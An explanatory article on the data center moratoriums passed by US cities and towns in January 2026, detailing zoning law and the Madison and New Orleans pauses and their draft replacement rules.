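# The Data Center Moratoriums Passed by US Cities and Towns in January 2026

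## Data centers, zoning and the pauses of January 2026

In January 2026, several US cities and towns temporarily stopped approving new data centers, which house computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The pauses ranged from about three months to a year. Madison, Wisconsin, New Orleans, and the small Michigan cities of Northville and Saline chose a year, while Roswell and Griffin, near Atlanta, chose shorter periods. Kansas City, Missouri, rewrote its data center rules that month without pausing approvals.

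In most of the places that paused data center development, no developer had filed a proposal. Officials were worried about their zoning codes, the local laws that divide a place into districts and list the land uses each district permits. Many of these codes did not mention data centers, or covered them only under an older heading such as "telecommunications center". Officials usually responded with a moratorium, a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving applications for one kind of development, to give planners time to write the missing rules.

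### From server room to hyperscale campus

Local governments define data centers broadly. Armada Township's *Resolution to Extend a One Hundred Eighty Day (180) Moratorium* (2026), from Macomb County, Michigan, applies the term to any facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for handling digital information, which includes buildings that otherwise have little in common.

The smallest kind is the server room that an office, hospital or laboratory keeps for its own computing. Planners treat it as an accessory use, meaning one that only serves the property's main, or principal, use. Madison's staff found about ten properties with data centers in the city, according to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* (2026). On seven, the servers supported some other business, and the largest of these installations was under 50,000 square feet. The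 other three had a data center as their principal use, and none of the three exceeded 10,000 square feet, roughly the area of two basketball courts.

In January 2026, Oakland University, north of Detroit, was planning something close to a colocation site, which is a building whose operator rents out space, power and cooling to several customers. Planet Detroit (2026) described a 26-megawatt building on a campus parking lot that would house the university's own servers and be marketed to commercial tenants. A megawatt (MW), or one million watts, is the usual unit for the power a data center draws at one time, and a server room normally needs far less than one.

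Hyperscale data centers are very large buildings or campuses, typically run by or for one big technology company, that draw from tens to thousands of megawatts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one proposal, Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, would cost $17 billion. *Georgia Moratoria* (mjbommar, 2026), an online inventory of local pauses, says the project would put about 4.3 million square feet of buildings on 829 acres and draw about 900 MW, some 35 times as much as the Oakland University building. WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) estimates that a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole current load of DTE, the Detroit-area utility, or roughly as much as 1.1 million homes.

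Residents mostly worry about power and water, but cities classify data centers by floor area because a zoning code can limit it. According to the City of Madison, Wisconsin municipalities may regulate building size but not energy or water use. Floor area is a rough proxy for power. Project Sail works out to about 200 watts per square foot. At that density, a 10,000-square-foot building, the threshold for Madison's pause, would draw around 2 MW, though the figure would vary with the equipment.

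### How zoning treats a new kind of building

Local governments in the US use a zoning map to assign every parcel of land to a district, such as residential, commercial or industrial, and the zoning code lists the uses permitted in each. Some uses are allowed by right, which means a project that meets the written standards needs no discretionary vote. Others need a special use permit, also called a conditional use permit. Officials decide on these applications case by case, usually after a public hearing, and can refuse them.

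When the table does not list a use, staff often look for the nearest one that it does list. Kansas City classified data centers as a "communications service establishment", a category for places like radio and television studios. Developers could therefore build a data center by right in most of the city, according to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning to make data centers harder* (2026). Madison used its "telecommunications center" category in the same way. In Wixom, Michigan, the code already permitted "data processing and other computer-related services" in certain districts, according to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium Authorizing Resolution 2026-06* (2026). A developer could plausibly argue that this wording covers a hyperscale campus.

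In *The Great Zoning Crackdown on Data Centers*, a newsletter from the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2026) argues that cities were largely right to regulate data centers like office buildings or TV studios, because their noise, emissions, traffic and water use have little effect on neighbors. He grants that their power use is unusual, but would deal with that by letting utilities and developers build more generating capacity. In the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*, an alder (council member) who co-sponsored the pause wrote that the size and number of the data centers in recent proposals were new. Both positions can be right about different buildings. A rule that suits servers on the ground floor of a downtown block may suit a campus of several hundred acres very badly, and a city can't separate the two if it has a single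 category for radio studios and the like.

A city can change what an owner may build by rezoning the property, which moves it into a different district, or by passing a text amendment, which changes the wording of the code and so the rules for everyone. Kansas City passed a text amendment that altered the code's use tables and added sections on data centers and on "large format uses", according to UMKC Center for Neighborhoods' *This Week at City Hall* (2025).

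Text amendments are slow because several bodies handle them in turn. In Northville, staff draft the changes, the planning commission reviews them and the city council decides, according to The Eagle's *Northville approves moratorium on data center construction* (2026). This is the normal sequence. A planning commission is an advisory panel, usually of appointed residents, that studies a question, holds public hearings and makes a recommendation. The elected body, which may be a city council, township board or county commission, makes the decision and need not follow the recommendation. In Solon Township, Michigan, the planning commission recommended a 90-day pause, as reported in FOX 17's *Solon Township Planning Commission approves 90-day moratorium on data centers*, and the board then adopted a six-month pause.

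According to mjbommar's inventory, Jones County, Georgia, adopted zoning amendments in September 2025 but had to rescind them because it had not given public notice in the way state law requires.

### What a moratorium stops and what it leaves alone

Silver Creek Township's *Resolution 2026 003 Data Centers* (2026) records the standard reason for a pause: the Michigan township's planning commission said it needed time to study the subject, draft amendments and hold hearings. During a pause, the local government takes no action on new applications. In the city of Saline, staff may not accept, consider or approve data center applications, The Sun Times News (2026) reported. Madison withholds zoning approval, which builders there need before they can get a building permit and, later, a certificate of occupancy. New Orleans uses an interim zoning district, which New Orleans City Council (2026)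 describes as a temporary zoning classification that restricts some kinds of development while the city considers permanent changes. The city also withholds the occupational licenses that data centers would need.

Existing data centers can keep operating, and projects that already have their approvals can generally proceed. Saline Summit's *Saline City Council Enacts One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* and WSB-TV's coverage of an earlier pause in LaGrange, Georgia, both report such exemptions. Madison's pause also exempts accessory uses, so a laboratory there can still add a server room.

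The exemptions matter most where a developer's request or agreement predates the pause. Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month pause in November 2025 while a rezoning request for a very large campus was pending. Opponents had expected the pause to freeze that request too and were angry to learn that it did not, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted*. The developer withdrew the request the following month. Genoa Township, also in Michigan, had an old development agreement that listed data centers among the allowed uses, including one building of 200,000 square feet. The township's lawyers advised that applying a moratorium to that agreement would violate state law, according to WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township*.

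A vested right entitles a developer to have officials judge a project under the rules in force at an earlier stage, such as when the developer filed the application or received a permit. States differ on when the right arises, but in any state, a town with an outdated code is safer acting before a developer applies. This largely explains why so many places passed moratoriums before anyone had proposed a data center there.

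A moratorium also has to end, and courts look at whether its length is reasonable for the work being done. Michigan case law generally supports six months to a year, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). Extensions are possible but not automatic. Saline's city manager told The Sun Times News that the city would have to show progress toward new rules, and Madison's officials say they are not allowed to use a pause to wait for the state to legislate. Some pauses end early, as in Mason, Michigan, which adopted one on 6 January 2026 and lifted it four weeks later, after the council had created a new zoning district, WKAR reports.

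### Why small places needed rules, and who acted first

Data centers have existed for decades, but most local governments had no reason to think about them until technology companies began spending billions of dollars on sites to train and run AI systems. Smart Cities Dive describes this spending as the background to the new local rules. The largest sites need hundreds of acres, so developers looked for land on farms and at the edges of towns. Tax policy influenced which states they tried. Detroit City Planning Commission (2026) dates the influx of proposals in Michigan to the state's tax exemptions for data centers, and Government Technology's *Madison, Wis., Joins Other Local Govts. in Data Center Pause* partly attributes Georgia's growth to tax incentives. The change was abrupt for local officials such as Robert Ellick, the supervisor of Solon Township, who said in February 2026 that he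 had "never even heard the word until last summer".

Georgia counties were among the first to respond with pauses. Douglas County, west of Atlanta, adopted a 90-day moratorium in March 2025 because several projects were pending there at once. Coweta County adopted a 180-day moratorium on 6 May in response to Project Sail, a proposed data center. Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025) counted it as the second in the metropolitan area. Coweta's pause changed the terms of Project Sail but did not prevent it. The pause expired in November, the county adopted a permanent data center ordinance in December, and in April 2026 its commissioners voted three to two to rezone the land for the project, with 17 conditions.

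Clarke County, Iowa, adopted a moratorium with no fixed end date in June 2025, and St. Charles, Missouri, moved in August to ban data center projects for a year. In September, LaGrange chose a 180-day moratorium.

Michigan's townships took up the practice late in the year. The dates and lengths are in mjbommar (2026), in *Michigan Moratoria*:

- Manchester Township, 14 October 2025: two years, or until new rules are in place
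- Howell Township, 20 November: six months
- Tyrone Township, 2 December: six months
- Green Charter Township, 9 December: one year
- Springfield Township, 11 December: 180 days

Clark Township, in the state's Upper Peninsula, had passed a one-year pause much earlier, on 24 June, after a noisy bitcoin mine caused a dispute in a nearby township. Howell had a proposed project to consider, and Springfield had an interested developer. Green Charter had neither, as far as the public record shows, and the same was true of most of the places that passed pauses in January.

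### The January actions

Some of the reported dates are wrong or uncertain. For Northville, WKAR gives 6 January and mjbommar gives 7 January. The later date is wrong, because WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026) carries images captured on the evening of 6 January, by which time the council had voted. Solon Township's board did not vote until Monday 9 February, as FOX 17's *Solon Township approves 6-month moratorium on data center proposals* (2026) shows, although residents had been pressing for a pause before that. The date of Oneida Township's vote is uncertain, because FOX 47 News' *Oneida Township puts 6-month hold on data center projects to craft guidelines* does not give it and neither WKAR nor mjbommar lists the township.

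The other dates are more certain. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reports that Roswell's pause ran through 12 April, which is consistent with a vote on 12 January. WSB-TV dates Griffin's vote to 13 January. The Saline Post confirms that Saline's council acted by resolution, a formal decision that does not itself amend the zoning code. The City of Kansas City, Missouri's *KC Development Code Refresh* dates the city's zoning change to 15 January.

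| Place | Date (2026) | Legal form | Length | Size threshold | Project pending? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northville, Michigan | By 6 January | Ordinance | 12 months | None reported | No | WXYZ; mjbommar |
| Roswell, Georgia | 12 January | Temporary emergency moratorium | 90 days | None reported | None named | FOX 5 Atlanta; mjbommar |
| Saline (city), Michigan | 12 January | Resolution | 1 year | None reported | No | The Saline Post; mjbommar |
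| Madison, Wisconsin | 13 January | Ordinance | To 24 January 2027 | Over 10,000 sq ft, principal use only | No | City of Madison |
| Griffin, Georgia | 13 January | Resolution, also covering cryptocurrency mining | 180 days | None reported | None confirmed | WSB-TV; mjbommar |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 15 January | **Zoning change, not a pause:** text amendment (Ordinance 251031) | No end date | 500,000 sq ft separates two new categories | Meta campus already under construction | City of Kansas City, Missouri; KCUR |
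| New Orleans, Louisiana | 28 January | Motion for an interim zoning district | 1 year | None reported | Yes, in New Orleans East | New Orleans City Council |
| Oneida Township, Michigan | Day not reported | Township board vote | 6 months | None reported | No, but a farmer had received an inquiry about his land | FOX 47 News |
| Solon Township, Michigan | 9 February | Township board vote | 6 months | None reported | None filed; one site under consideration | FOX 17; FOX 17 |

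Many other places adopted pauses in January, including Saginaw, Pontiac, Grand Blanc Township and Williamstown Township in Michigan, and Covington, Fayetteville and Thomas County in Georgia. Williamstown Township, near Lansing, adopted a twelve-month moratorium, according to its *Synopsis 1 14 26 Board Meeting* (2026).

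## Madison, Wisconsin: a one-year pause with no project pending

Madison was probably the first municipality in Wisconsin to pause data center approvals. When Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway proposed the pause in December 2025, Jerry Deschane, who runs the League of Wisconsin Municipalities, said his group knew of no such ordinance in the state. His remark appears in Construction Owners' *Madison Moves Toward One-Year Data Center Pause* (2025), a trade-press version of a story from the Madison paper Isthmus. *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory up to April 2026, lists only one other pause, in Manitowoc County.

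Madison had received no data center applications by the end of November 2026. The council had acted because companies were proposing data centers elsewhere in Wisconsin, including at a site just north of the city.

### A $12 billion proposal next door

Wisconsin had about 40 data centers in January 2026, most of them tiny compared with seven very large projects, according to WPR. Three of the seven were under construction, in Beaver Dam, Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. Developers had proposed the other four in Janesville, Kenosha, Menomonie and DeForest, a village of 12,000 people on Madison's northern side.

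In DeForest, the Virginia company QTS Data Centers wanted to build a $12 billion campus on about 1,600 acres of farmland. The land was in the neighboring town of Vienna, so the village of DeForest would have had to annex it. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that village staff had been meeting with QTS and the utility Alliant Energy since March 2025 but announced the proposal only in October. Residents had some warning that developers were interested in the area, because *Developer Wants to Build Data Center Campus in Dane County* (Schulz, 2025) had reported in July on plans for up to 15 buildings over ten years in the county, which contains both Madison and DeForest.

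In January 2026 the village published a draft agreement with more than a dozen requirements for QTS. The company would have guaranteed $1.2 billion in taxable property value, which would have brought the village, schools and other local bodies about $12 million a year. It would also have paid tens of millions of dollars toward the Yahara River, affordable housing and other needs. Tyler Byrnes, a researcher at the nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum, told Kertscher that other development agreements did not contain such terms.

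The offer failed anyway, and on 27 January the village announced that the project was "not feasible", one day after Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported on the secrecy around the state's large data center projects. The village board then unanimously rejected the annexation, according to In Business Madison's *DeForest data center project officially rejected*. Kertscher attributes the village's decision to outright objections to data centers, misinformation about their effects and anger that the village had kept the talks quiet.

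Madison's council therefore debated its pause while a very large project was still pending in a neighboring community. Days before the mayor's proposal reached the council, local activist groups, including 350 Wisconsin, had rallied for a statewide halt. Construction Owners reported that a Marquette Law School poll had found that 55% of Wisconsin residents thought the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits. The question was about large data centers in general, not a pause in Madison, but the result suggests that the council was taking little political risk.

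### From proposal to ordinance in five weeks

Rhodes-Conway's main argument was that the zoning code did not define a data center. She said the city had "barely started" to research how other places handled data centers. She shared residents' concerns about energy and water, and she doubted that a data center would be the best use of the city's scarce land. She was more open to a multi-story building that recirculated its cooling water and piped its waste heat to a neighbor.

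Ten alders backed the proposal at first. The Common Council took it up on 9 December 2025 as File 91135 and referred it to the Plan Commission, as the City of Madison's *Common Council New Business Summaries* (2025) records. By the time the commission met in January, 12 alders had co-sponsored it, according to *Madison Panel Backs One-Year Data Center Pause*, an automated news digest from Particle.news.

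The Plan Commission unanimously recommended the pause on Monday 12 January. The council voted the following evening, though In Business Madison's *Madison passes one-year moratorium on data center projects* reported the commission's vote as final passage. Meagan Tuttle, the city's planning director, told commissioners that the rules for telecommunications centers no longer matched the way companies store, process and transmit data. Staff also listed effects they wanted to study, including traffic, noise, air quality, the city's finances, and demand for electricity, water and emergency services.

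At the council meeting, a power engineer in the audience argued that the cost of upgrading the grid was a bigger problem than water. He said residents of Virginia could expect their electric bills to rise 25% by 2030. David Aguayo of the Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce objected that a year was too long and would affect the city's technology sector. Alder Tag Evers answered that the council was not trying to shut the industry out and needed the time to learn. Another alder, John Guequierre, said, "We're going to have data centers", and called the pause essential for deciding which ones. Government Technology reported that the vote was unanimous.

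Aguayo's objection is hard to test. The pause stopped no known project, but the city cannot count any companies that considered Madison and went elsewhere because of the moratorium.

### How the pause works

The ordinance added section 28.140 to the city code. Any new use needs a zoning certificate before it can occupy land, a building or a tenant space. During the pause, the city cannot grant one for a new data center or telecommunications center that has more than 10,000 square feet of floor area and is the principal use of the property, so the owner cannot get a building permit either.

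The ordinance also covers telecommunications centers because Madison had been classifying data centers as such. If the council had paused only "data centers", a developer could have applied to build one as a telecommunications center.

The exemption for accessory uses has no size limit. A research lab could add a 20,000-square-foot server hall for its own work, but a company could not open one that size if its main business was renting it out to customers.

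The pause lasts 12 months from the date the ordinance took effect, or until new data center rules take effect, if that happens sooner. It applies only to applications that arrive after the effective date, according to a zoning staff memo that a co-sponsoring alder quoted on the City of Madison website. The council voted on 13 January and the ordinance took effect on 24 January, so the pause expires on 24 January 2027 at the latest. In principle, a developer could have filed under the old rules in the 11 days between the vote and the effective date.

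The city's code set no specific standards for data centers, and the alder wrote that it gave policymakers no up-to-date way to consider whether a project's size or location was appropriate. The City of Madison warns that if the pause ended with nothing to replace it, almost any type of data center could be allowed wherever businesses operate, "with very few controls in place".

### What staff found and what the city can control

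City staff identified the ten or so properties described earlier by combining records from Madison's Building Energy Savings Program with commercial maps of data centers. Of the three whose principal use is a data center, one is downtown, one is in a mixed-use district and one is on industrial land. The city had received no complaints about any of the ten. This is reassuring about small data centers but weak evidence about large ones, since Madison has none.

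Staff also had to establish what the law allowed them to do. According to the City of Madison, a Wisconsin municipality can use zoning to regulate:

- which land uses a district allows
- the size of buildings and lots
- how much of a lot the main use covers
- setbacks, meaning the distance from lot lines and neighboring uses

Other city codes already deal with noise, lighting, stormwater and the quality of sewer discharge. The city has no power over a data center's water and energy use, where its energy comes from, what utilities charge for that energy or anything the state building code governs. Its zoning code also cannot treat a data center that runs AI models differently from one that stores a company's files.

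Explaining the reasons for the pause, an alder told residents in the City of Madison's *Meeting and Event Highlights for the Week of January 12, 2026* (2026) that data centers could strain the power grid, conflict with the city's climate goals and need a great deal of water for cooling. When the pause ends, Madison can address these problems only indirectly, by limiting the size of the buildings or keeping them out of certain districts.

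The city also cannot demand payments like those DeForest negotiated. Officials said at a public meeting on 3 June 2026 that the city cannot make community benefits a condition of zoning approval, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison* (2026). Tuttle said that developers in Wisconsin negotiate such benefits when they want something else from a municipality, such as financial incentives or annexation. She mentioned one project with an annexation agreement that "does not seem to be moving forward", almost certainly the DeForest project.

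### Writing the replacement rules

At the June meeting, a resident asked where a hyperscale data center could go in Madison. Tuttle said staff knew of no single property big enough. A developer might be able to assemble several parcels at the edge of the city, most likely on the east side, where the utilities have more capacity.

Staff had not yet drafted any rules. They spent June explaining the city's powers to the Sustainable Madison Committee and the Plan Commission, and they presented a draft framework to the commission on 29 September. In October they took it to two other committees and a second public meeting.

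Staff tightened the framework, cutting the maximum size of a data center from 100,000 square feet to 75,000. For buildings in the largest size class still allowed, they increased the residential buffer from 300 feet to 500 and added a 300-foot buffer from other non-industrial areas. The mayor and Alder Derek Field sponsored the resulting ordinance, which went to the council on 24 November.

It sorts data centers by floor area and assigns each class to its own districts, as the City of Madison sets out:

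| Floor area (sq ft) | Where the ordinance would allow it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Mixed-use, commercial, downtown, urban and Traditional Employment districts | No ground-floor space in most of the city |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | Other employment districts and campus institutional districts | The same, plus a noise plan and 1,000 feet from any other data center over 10,000 sq ft |
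| 50,000 to 75,000 | Industrial-Limited, Industrial-General and Airport districts | All of the above, plus 500 feet from residential areas and 300 feet from other non-industrial areas |
| Over 75,000 | Nowhere | Not applicable |

No data center could go in a residential district. The city says all existing data centers would comply. One of the small ones is in an Industrial-Limited district, so the industrial districts would presumably accept small data centers as well as large ones, although the city does not state this explicitly in its summary.

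The size cap and the 1,000-foot spacing rule together effectively ban data center campuses. The cap applies to each zoning lot, according to The Madison Focal's *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026), so a developer could not put several 75,000-square-foot buildings on one property. If the developer bought the lots next door, the spacing rule would still prohibit a second data center of more than 10,000 square feet within 1,000 feet of the first, an area of about 72 acres.

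The largest building the ordinance allows would be small by current industry standards, with less than 2% of the floor area of Project Sail in Georgia. At the same density of equipment, it would draw about 15 MW.

The developer of any data center over 10,000 square feet would have to show before construction how the building would comply with the city's noise ordinance. The developer would also have to put solid walls around mechanical equipment and emergency generators. A separate ordinance would raise the fines for daily and repeated noise violations. Staff believe the size and location limits would keep these buildings no noisier than other facilities of similar size in Madison. That may be optimistic, since servers need far more cooling per square foot than most offices do. If staff are wrong, the city will have to rely on the noise plans and the fines.

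### One building under three sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to put up a 60,000-square-foot building and rent out server space in it.

Under the old code, staff would have classified the data center as a telecommunications center. The company could have looked for a site in most areas where businesses operate. The code had no data center standards on size, spacing or noise plans, so the main constraints would have been the district's general rules and the ordinary noise ordinance.

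During the moratorium, Madison cannot issue a zoning certificate in any district for a building over 10,000 square feet whose principal use is a data center. A company could still open a data center of 10,000 square feet or less, or wait for the moratorium to end.

Under the proposed ordinance, the building would fall into the 50,000-to-75,000-square-foot class. The company would need a site in an industrial or airport district at least 500 feet from residential areas, 300 feet from other non-industrial areas and 1,000 feet from any other data center over 10,000 square feet. It would also have to submit its noise plan and wall off its equipment. It could later add no more than 15,000 square feet on the same lot.

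The company might do better to shrink the design to 49,000 square feet. The 500-foot and 300-foot buffers would no longer apply, and the company could also build in employment and campus districts. Thresholds like these tend to lead developers to build just under the limit, and Madison would probably see some buildings like that.

### Thirteen days to spare

In June, Christie Baumel, the deputy mayor for housing and sustainability, expected the ordinance to enter the legislative process in September or October and the council to vote "probably in December". The schedule has since slipped. The Plan Commission heard public comment on 30 November but made no decision. It plans to vote on its recommendation on 11 January 2027, after two other committees review the text, and the pause expires 13 days later.

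The city may have even less time than that. The moratorium took effect 11 days after the council passed it. If the new ordinance takes as long, the council would have to pass it by 13 January for the rules to be in place when the pause ends. This is feasible, since the council acted one day after the commission in 2026, but it leaves almost no time for amendments. If the pause ended with no new rules and no extension, the telecommunications center category would apply again, and a developer who filed then might be able to hold the city to it.

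According to the City of Madison, the council may give the pause "a short extension in order to complete specific objectives". Finishing an ordinance already before the council appears to be such an objective. The city says it cannot use the pause to block development indefinitely.

Madison also cannot wait for a state law, though many of the people involved would like one. In the announcement of the ordinance, Rhodes-Conway urged lawmakers to regulate data centers and give local governments more tools. Amy Barrilleaux of the environmental group Clean Wisconsin told The Madison Focal that Madison's rules could help nearby residents but that a "piecemeal approach" was not working for Wisconsin, because the power plants and water use affect people far outside any one city. Her group wants a statewide pause on AI data centers.

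### Dane County's 18-month pause

Dane County, which surrounds Madison, has also adopted a pause. It had already set up an Advisory Committee on Data Centers, and Madison's alders hoped to learn from the committee's research. In May 2026, county supervisors became concerned that developers might file proposals before the committee had finished. The resolution they introduced on 15 May would have stopped zoning permits for all data centers for 18 months (Dane County, 2026).

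A committee then narrowed it to hyperscale data centers, and the full board approved that version on 4 June, the day after Madison's public meeting. WisBusiness' *Dane County Board* (2026) reports that the county defines hyperscale as at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet of floor space. Many buildings that meet this low threshold would be a small fraction of the size of the campuses that the industry calls hyperscale. But a building must meet both tests, so the county's pause would not cover a large hall with few servers, whereas Madison's counts only floor area.

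The resolution went to the county executive, Melissa Agard, for her signature. By August, The Business News' *‘Purely a proactive approach’* (2026) listed Dane County among the Wisconsin places with a moratorium. By then, an alder in Sheboygan, about 100 miles away, had said the county's effort inspired her city's pause.

The county's pause applies only in towns that use county zoning, not in cities, villages or towns with their own codes. The county board's chair, Patrick Miles, asked those places to consider their own pauses. A city or village can also take land out of the county's jurisdiction by annexing it from a town, which DeForest would have had to do for QTS.

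## New Orleans: a citywide stop prompted by one proposal

Unlike Madison, which paused approvals with no project in the city, New Orleans acted because a company called MS Solar Grid Data wanted to build a data center near homes in New Orleans East. On 28 January 2026, the city council stopped data center approvals citywide, and the developer gave up on the site the same day. The council outlined its proposal for permanent rules on 3 December but has yet to vote on it.

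### The plan for New Orleans East

The site was near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard. In December 2025, MS Solar Grid Data met with area residents, as the city requires before a developer applies to rezone land. In a letter announcing the meeting, the company said it wanted to rezone two plots from single-family residential to commercial and build a data center in two phases, according to WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026).

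Residents knew little else about the project. The company was formed in early 2024 and described its business as solar-powered data centers, but it had not told the city how much power or water the proposed one would use. Dawn Hebert, the president of a neighborhood advisory committee, said it was not returning calls. Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026) reported that the company sent nobody to the council's January meeting.

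Nearby residents expected noise, light pollution and lower property values. They and several council members also worried about the electric grid and the water supply. Louisiana already had one very large project, Hyperion, a $27 billion data center that Meta is building in Richland Parish, in the north of the state. The utility Entergy has to build three power plants to supply it.

Mayor Helena Moreno also opposed the New Orleans East project. She said on Instagram that she had first heard of it from a newspaper article, according to Audacy's *Moreno staunchly opposed to data center construction*.

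The council could have stopped the project by refusing the rezoning it needed, but a refusal would have applied only to those two plots. The next developer might have chosen land already zoned commercial and asked for a permit to build offices.

The developer, MS Solar Grid Data, withdrew within hours of the vote and blamed the council's motions, according to WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026). WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026) reported that the company said it would build in another parish and that supporters complained the council had voted against jobs. Other parishes were still open to such projects. In April, the St. Charles Parish council rejected an eight-month pause by five votes to three, according to the online inventory *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026).

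### Two motions and an ordinance

The council passed two motions 6–0 at its special meeting on 28 January. Council President JP Morrell and Jason Hughes, whose district includes most of New Orleans East, sponsored both.

In the first, M-26-62, the council told the City Planning Commission to hold a hearing on permanent rules. The commission was to consider how the zoning code should define data centers, which districts should allow them, and what standards they should meet, including for density and soundproofing.

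The second, M-26-63, began the process of creating an interim zoning district, the city's form of moratorium. The City of New Orleans' *Article 19 Temporary Prohibitions*, part of the zoning code, sets out three steps for creating one. The council passes a motion, the planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council passes an ordinance. City agencies must start refusing conflicting applications once the council passes the motion. A developer who filed a complete application before the motion can still have it processed under the old rules, but MS Solar Grid Data had filed nothing.

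This explains why the council did not adopt the formal restrictions until August, although the city had been turning away data centers since January. In late April, the planning commission was still reviewing the interim district.

New Orleans's pause is stricter than Madison's, which exempts small data centers and accessory server rooms of any size, such as those in hospitals. New Orleans exempts only accessory server and telecommunications rooms under 2,000 square feet. Motion M-26-62 also defines data centers to include server farms and cryptocurrency mines.

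### When the pause ends

City records imply two different end dates for the moratorium. The agenda for the January meeting, New Orleans City Council's *Special Meeting of the City Council* (2026), describes a pause lasting one year from the motion's adoption, which would end on 28 January 2027. In July, however, planning staff wrote in the New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* that the one-year moratorium would begin with the ordinance, in which case it would run until August 2027.

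August 2027 is the likelier end date because it fits how the city has treated other interim districts. One that restricted hotels without round-the-clock staff, for example, dates from an ordinance of 30 July 2025, and the city lists it as having expired on 30 July 2026. Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city* also put the end of the data center pause in mid-2027. However, a developer who wanted to build sooner could cite the agenda to argue for January.

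The council can extend the pause by ordinance for 180 days. It can add up to 180 more days only if the study is unfinished and no report has reached the council by then. That will be hard to argue now that members are working from the staff's recommendations. Once a pause expires, the city must wait at least a year before imposing a similar one on the same area.

### Defining data centers in order to ban them

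Morrell told the January meeting, "To ban data centers, you have to define them." Without a definition, he argued, a developer could exploit the gap in the zoning code by describing a data center as a use the code allowed.

The risk was real but narrower than Morrell made it sound. The city's Department of Safety and Permits had already decided that the code did not include data centers as a use and that the council would have to amend it to allow one. An open application to build a data center should therefore have failed, but a company might have succeeded by applying to build offices and filling them with servers. The New Orleans East plan looked much like that. Planning staff described it as a request to build offices for use as a data center, and Axios cited a local television report that called it a "prefabricated office building for computers".

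Morrell also wanted to avoid repeating the city's long legal fight over short-term rentals, which it regulated only after they had become common. Since 2018, the city has created at least five interim districts in its zoning code to restrict such rentals.

Some of the strongest critics of data centers at the meeting opposed the motions. Osarumwense Adun, a community advocate, told council members they were "paving a pathway" for a data center once the pause ended. Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, who chairs the Sierra Club's Delta Chapter, asked why the council did not ban data centers outright, since research had already documented their environmental effects. She also thought developers could use the appeals process to get around the pause. Hughes blamed the Sierra Club for confusing the public, and Morrell called Bradford Rosenberg obstinate. She called the members jerks and sat down.

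Morrell said the law required appeals, and the zoning code mostly supports him. A motion that starts an interim district must cover an appeal procedure where one applies. In the city's earlier interim districts, appeals generally ended with a council vote, so a developer could get an exemption from the moratorium only if a majority of members approved it.

The worry about definitions was better founded. Morrell said the council would "actively prohibit" data centers, but under the text of M-26-62 the city could still permit some kinds with suitable controls. Aimee McCarron, another council member, spoke of "carefully balancing economic interests" in the council's statement after the vote.

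A future council could allow data centers whatever this one decided, since it can amend the zoning code. But defining data centers and listing suitable districts for them would make approval easier. A company that was open about its plans would need permission only for its own project, whereas the old code required it to get the council to change the rules for the whole city.

Secrecy elsewhere in Louisiana also gave residents reason to be suspicious. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group in New Orleans, cited reporting that at least one official for every parish in the state had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The village of DeForest, next to Madison, Wisconsin, had lost public trust through similar secrecy.

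### The environmental justice argument

Several of the council's supporters saw the proposal as part of a longer pattern. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, a research and advocacy group, said that New Orleans East had long been a "sacrifice zone", where industrial projects benefit companies and leave Black residents with the pollution and health risks. The group welcomed the moratorium as a small victory.

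Council member Lesli Harris made a broader claim, that data centers are "often placed in Black and Brown communities" and harm their environment, economy and health. Her statement gave no figures, and New Orleans offers little evidence either way, because its existing data centers are in downtown office buildings. Hughes spoke only about this proposal, saying that people who would not want something in their own backyards should not put it in his constituents' backyards. His argument is the easiest to defend, because the developer had picked land zoned for single-family houses and would have needed the city to change that zoning.

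The Deep South Center asked the city to do four things during the pause:

- assess the environmental and health effects of data centers in full
- consult the residents most affected
- keep industrial facilities out of residential areas
- invest in infrastructure and economic opportunity that does not harm health

The city has gone furthest on the third, with a proposed buffer around residential zoning, and has done less on the first two. Planning staff studied land use and utilities, and would leave each developer to estimate a project's effects. Staff also convened a working group to help write the rules. The Alliance for Affordable Energy had suggested including community representatives, but all the participants came from city bodies and utilities.

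### What planning staff found

In January, officials expected recommendations in about two months and the whole process to take four or five months. The planning commission postponed the matter in March because staff wanted more time. At the hearing, members of the public opposed allowing data centers at all. On 23 April the council gave the commission another six months.

Staff then convened the working group, which met on 13 May, 17 June and 8 July. It included Entergy, the Sewerage and Water Board, the city's permitting and property departments, the council and its Utility Regulatory Office. Staff published their report on 21 July as Zoning Docket 036/26.

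Staff used an online directory to find at least four data centers in the city. Lumen, Cogent and Fogo Solutions run them in ordinary downtown office buildings, and one occupies part of a tenth floor. Staff could not get any of the companies to say how much space or power their sites used. A Lumen spokeswoman told Axios that its sites were closer to "an airport hub for data" than to traditional data centers, because they connect networks and do little heavy computing.

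The city government is a data center customer too. It kept its servers on the third floor of City Hall until after Hurricane Ida in 2021. It now pays DartPoints to store its data in Baton Rouge, with backup in Shreveport.

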